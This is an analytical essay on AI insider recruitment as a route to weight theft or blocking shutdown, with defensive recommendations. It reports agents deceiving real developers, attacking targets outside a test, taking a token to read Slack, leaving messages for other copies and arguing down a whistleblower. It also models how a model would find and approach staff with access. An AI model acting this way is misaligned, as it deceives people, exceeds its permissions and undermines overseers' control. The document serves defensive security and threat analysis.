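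It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, its reasoning shows that it thought the website hosting the project was probably real, but it seems to have thought the developers were part of the test. This only partly excuses the agent, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do as much damage as one that knows it isn't.

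AISI then built a simulated version of the situation for Astra, with no connection to real systems. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions cut the rate about thirtyfold, but a company that ran 1,000 equally tempting tasks a day would still expect four attempts daily (own calculation). Very few ordinary tasks are so tempting, and Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated.

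The July agent sought human help because this seemed useful for its task, and AISI reports no sign that it wanted to escape. A model may therefore try to recruit someone without having any lasting plan against its developer. It would still need a goal that stealing weights or blocking a shutdown would serve. Wanting to finish a long task could be enough reason to block a shutdown that would interrupt it. Stealing weights is a less obvious way to finish a task, so the July incident is weaker evidence that a model would recruit someone for theft than that it would recruit someone to block a shutdown.

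### Finding the people with access

The July agent chose the wrong person. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent mistakenly thought the maintainer's software would give it control of a system in the challenge. Even if he had accepted the code, the agent would not have solved the task.

An agent inside an AI company would have much better information. Organisation charts show who runs a team, on-call rotas show who can restart a service tonight, and code records show who approved earlier changes. Software for requesting access may list the people who can approve it, because employees need to know whom to ask. An internal assistant can also combine details from many documents. The engineer charged in the OpenAI recording-device case allegedly had one do this to learn about executives' meetings.

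People with informal or indirect power are harder to identify. For example, an administrator who can change the list of approvers could release the weights alone, but this may not be documented anywhere. An agent that maintains the permission system could work it out from the settings. Most other agents would easily find the formal approvers but have much more trouble identifying the administrator.

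A developer can reduce what agents learn by applying least privilege to documents as well as weights. It can also have its approval software forward requests without naming the approver, and log who asks which people have access. These measures also work against human recruiters who use an employee's account.

Access limits fail if an agent gets around its permissions. OpenAI had the model Astra redo a sample of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation. In one task, where the user had asked for help investigating duplicate notifications, Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read messages on the company's Slack, a workplace chat system. Nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted it to take the token. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it flagged Astra more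 often for searching for credentials.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In an emergency, staff may lose time finding someone who can act. Colleagues who don't know that a person can copy the weights have less reason to worry when that person starts behaving oddly. A sensible approach would be to hide the full list from agents but let the security team and close colleagues see it.

### Reaching them

Many people with access already talk to AI models every day. Apollo Research counts contact with security-cleared staff as a form of access, alongside access to documents and networks. It reports that the US military's AI platform has had more than 1.3 million users. At an AI developer, an engineer who can read the weights probably spends much of the day working with agents, so a model wouldn't need to contact that engineer unprompted.

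However, the copy of a model that has identified an approver may not be the one the approver is using. If copies share no memory and can't exchange messages, the copy talking to the approver may not know that person's role. But developers can't assume that copies will stay separate. In AISI's July tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

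A developer could let an agent write only to the person who assigned its task, and require permission for any other message. It could also block agents from contacting people outside the company, which would keep them from reaching employees through personal accounts. AISI responded to the incident by tightening control of internet access in its tests. Some agents need to contact several people, for instance to arrange a code review, so a complete ban would make them less useful. The developer could instead record those messages for the security team to check.

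### How persuasive are models?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. In the first experiment, half of the conversations took 14 minutes or less.

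| Persuader | Average shift towards the statement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and stood to win up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

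The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

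The fourth experiment measured what people did. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The fading would matter little to a model that needed an insider to act once, on the same day, but a model that needed help for months would have to keep persuading the insider.

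Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

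| Treatment | Shift on a scale of support | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from chance, but the shift on the broader scale was barely statistically significant.

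The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Among people who encountered the subject because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still just 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

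Similarly, an internal assistant might talk to an engineer every day but would rarely have a natural reason to discuss whether someone should release the weights. It would have more chances to influence the engineer's views on related subjects, such as whether the company's safety rules are excessive. The experiment suggests that eight weeks of such attempts would change those views little, at least if the model stayed subtle.

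### Why neither result measures willingness to commit a crime

Participants in both experiments risked nothing by changing their answers. Even the donations came from a bonus of at most £1 that the researchers had provided. An insider who steals weights risks prison and the end of a career. Most people persuaded that AI companies should be more open would still refuse to steal from one.

The figures are also average shifts on a scale of agreement, so a 13-point shift doesn't mean that 13 percent of people would do something they had previously refused to do. Someone can move from strong to mild opposition and still say no. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

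Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it. Staff with access to model weights, however, have usually been told many times to protect them, and some have signed agreements to do so. The participants were also paid to have the conversations, while an engineer can end the chat or call the security team.

Other differences favor the recruiter. It can target people who are angry, frightened or in debt instead of having to persuade the average person. It can also offer money, which neither experiment tested, or make threats. Levy, Yang and Pelrine surveyed eight experts for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026). On average, the experts expected AI persuasion to be effective against human control, but they disagreed sharply about how effective. Their disagreement is unsurprising because no experiment has tested a comparable crime.

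The experiments are more relevant to deceived approvers, who only have to be persuaded that a request is legitimate. Approving it may not feel like a sacrifice at the time. The finding that participants rarely noticed inaccurate claims is therefore more worrying for code review than for bribery.

### Would anyone report it?

In the July incident, a bystander named Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed that the proposed code was malicious and warned the maintainer. The agent argued back. Demir did not realise it was an AI, and he told Reuters that he briefly began to doubt himself, according to SC Media. He then tested the code safely, with help from another AI model, and confirmed that it was malicious.

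One person's warning was enough because the discussion was public and the maintainer listened. In a private conversation with an employee, there may be no one else present to give a warning. AISI noticed only when its security systems detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

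In the eight-week experiment, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it, but trusted and used it about as much. However, they had no duty to report anything, and the subject was harmless. An employee would have a much clearer reason to tell someone if a model asked them to break the law.

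The open conversation shifted people's views about ten times as much as the covert chatbot did, and caused about 12 times as large an increase in their sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (own calculation). In this experiment, then, the covert approach was not clearly more persuasive than the open one for a given amount of suspicion.

### Repeated approaches

A model that fails with one person can try another, so the chance of a report matters as much as the chance of success. Suppose it approaches people one at a time. Each approach succeeds with probability *s*, leads to a report with probability *r*, and otherwise comes to nothing. Approaches that come to nothing don't change the outcome. Among the rest, a share *s*/(*s* + *r*) are successes. The chance of winning *k* recruits before the first report is therefore at most

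(*s*/(*s* + *r*))*ᵏ*.

With *s* at 5 percent, the results (own calculation) are:

| Recruits needed | 50% of approaches reported | 5% of approaches reported |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 50% |
| Two | 0.8% | 25% |
| Three | 0.08% | 12.5% |

The values of *s* and *r* are invented, and nobody has measured either for staff at an AI developer. The formula depends only on their ratio, so a cautious model that halved both its chance of success and its chance of being reported on each approach would face the same overall odds, though it would need about twice as many approaches.

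The calculation assumes that *s* and *r* are the same for everyone and that one person's response doesn't affect another's. It also assumes that recruits stay loyal and that a report ends the campaign before the next approach. Under these assumptions, the result is an upper limit, because the formula allows for an unlimited number of approaches and a real list of people is finite. If the assumptions are wrong, the true chance could be higher.

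An insider who agrees to help the model may confess a few days later, which would make the plan less likely to succeed. But a first recruit could also vouch for the plan to a friend, who would then be easier to win over.

The assumption about timing matters more for AI than for a human recruiter, because many copies of a model can talk to many people at once. If a model approached all 20 people on a list simultaneously, with *s* at 5 percent, the chance that at least two agreed would be 26 percent, however many others reported it (own calculation). With *r* at 50 percent, about ten people would report the attempt. The company would almost certainly find out, but its ability to stop the two recruits would depend on how quickly it suspended their access. A delay before any transfer, like the one RAND's SL4 requires for code changes, would give it more time.

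### The trade-off in short access lists

A short access list contains fewer people who might give in, but each of them is easier to single out. If a model or a foreign intelligence service needs any one of five people, it can concentrate on those five instead of learning a little about many people on a list of 100.

The repeated-approach calculation can be adapted to lists of different lengths. This table gives the chance of winning two recruits before the first report, when each person is approached once and *s* is 5 percent (own calculation):

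| People on the list | 50% of approaches reported | 5% of approaches reported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 25% |

When people seldom report an approach, cutting the list from 20 people to five reduces the risk more than sevenfold. The length of the list hardly matters when half of them report it, because the first report usually comes within the first few approaches. A company with 20 people on its list, few of whom would report an approach, would therefore reduce its risk more by getting half of them to report than by removing 15 people.

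Singling people out could cancel the benefit of a shorter list. If each person approached has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, a list of five is safer than a list of 20 unless the extra attention raises each person's chance of agreeing from 5 percent to about 15 percent. Velez and colleagues note that research on tailoring political messages to individuals has found modest effects, which suggests that tripling the chance would be difficult. But those findings are weak evidence about the effect of months of attention to one person's debts or grievances. If the chance of reporting is 50 percent, a rise in the chance of agreeing from 5 percent to about 5.4 percent would cancel the benefit, though the risk would stay below 1 percent.

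Defenders can also focus on a short list of people. Apollo Research notes that the US government already vets its workforce continuously, monitors user activity on classified networks, and tries to help people who seem to be moving towards harming their organisation. A company could do much of this, and could also teach the people on its list what an approach might look like, give each a named person to call, and treat a false alarm as a good result. If a model targeted five people who each had a 15 percent chance of agreeing, raising the reporting rate from 5 to 50 percent would cut the chance of two recruits from about 15 percent to 5 percent (own calculation).

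Supporting employees matters most when someone tries to coerce them. A threat to reveal an affair or a gambling debt loses much of its force if the employee can tell the company about it without being dismissed. Employees have to believe this before anyone threatens them, because someone who expects to lose their job will hide the problem from the security team as well. Monitoring needs care too, because people who feel constantly watched may become resentful, and resentment is one of the things a recruiter would look for.

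Choosing approvers at random gives more protection when the list of approvers is longer. If any two of 20 people may approve a transfer, two recruits can approve it themselves. If software instead chooses two approvers at random for each request, the chance that it picks both recruits is one in 190, compared with one in ten on a list of five (own calculations). The recruits could arrange for repeated requests, but with the list of 20, at least one honest approver would see an average of 189 out of every 190.
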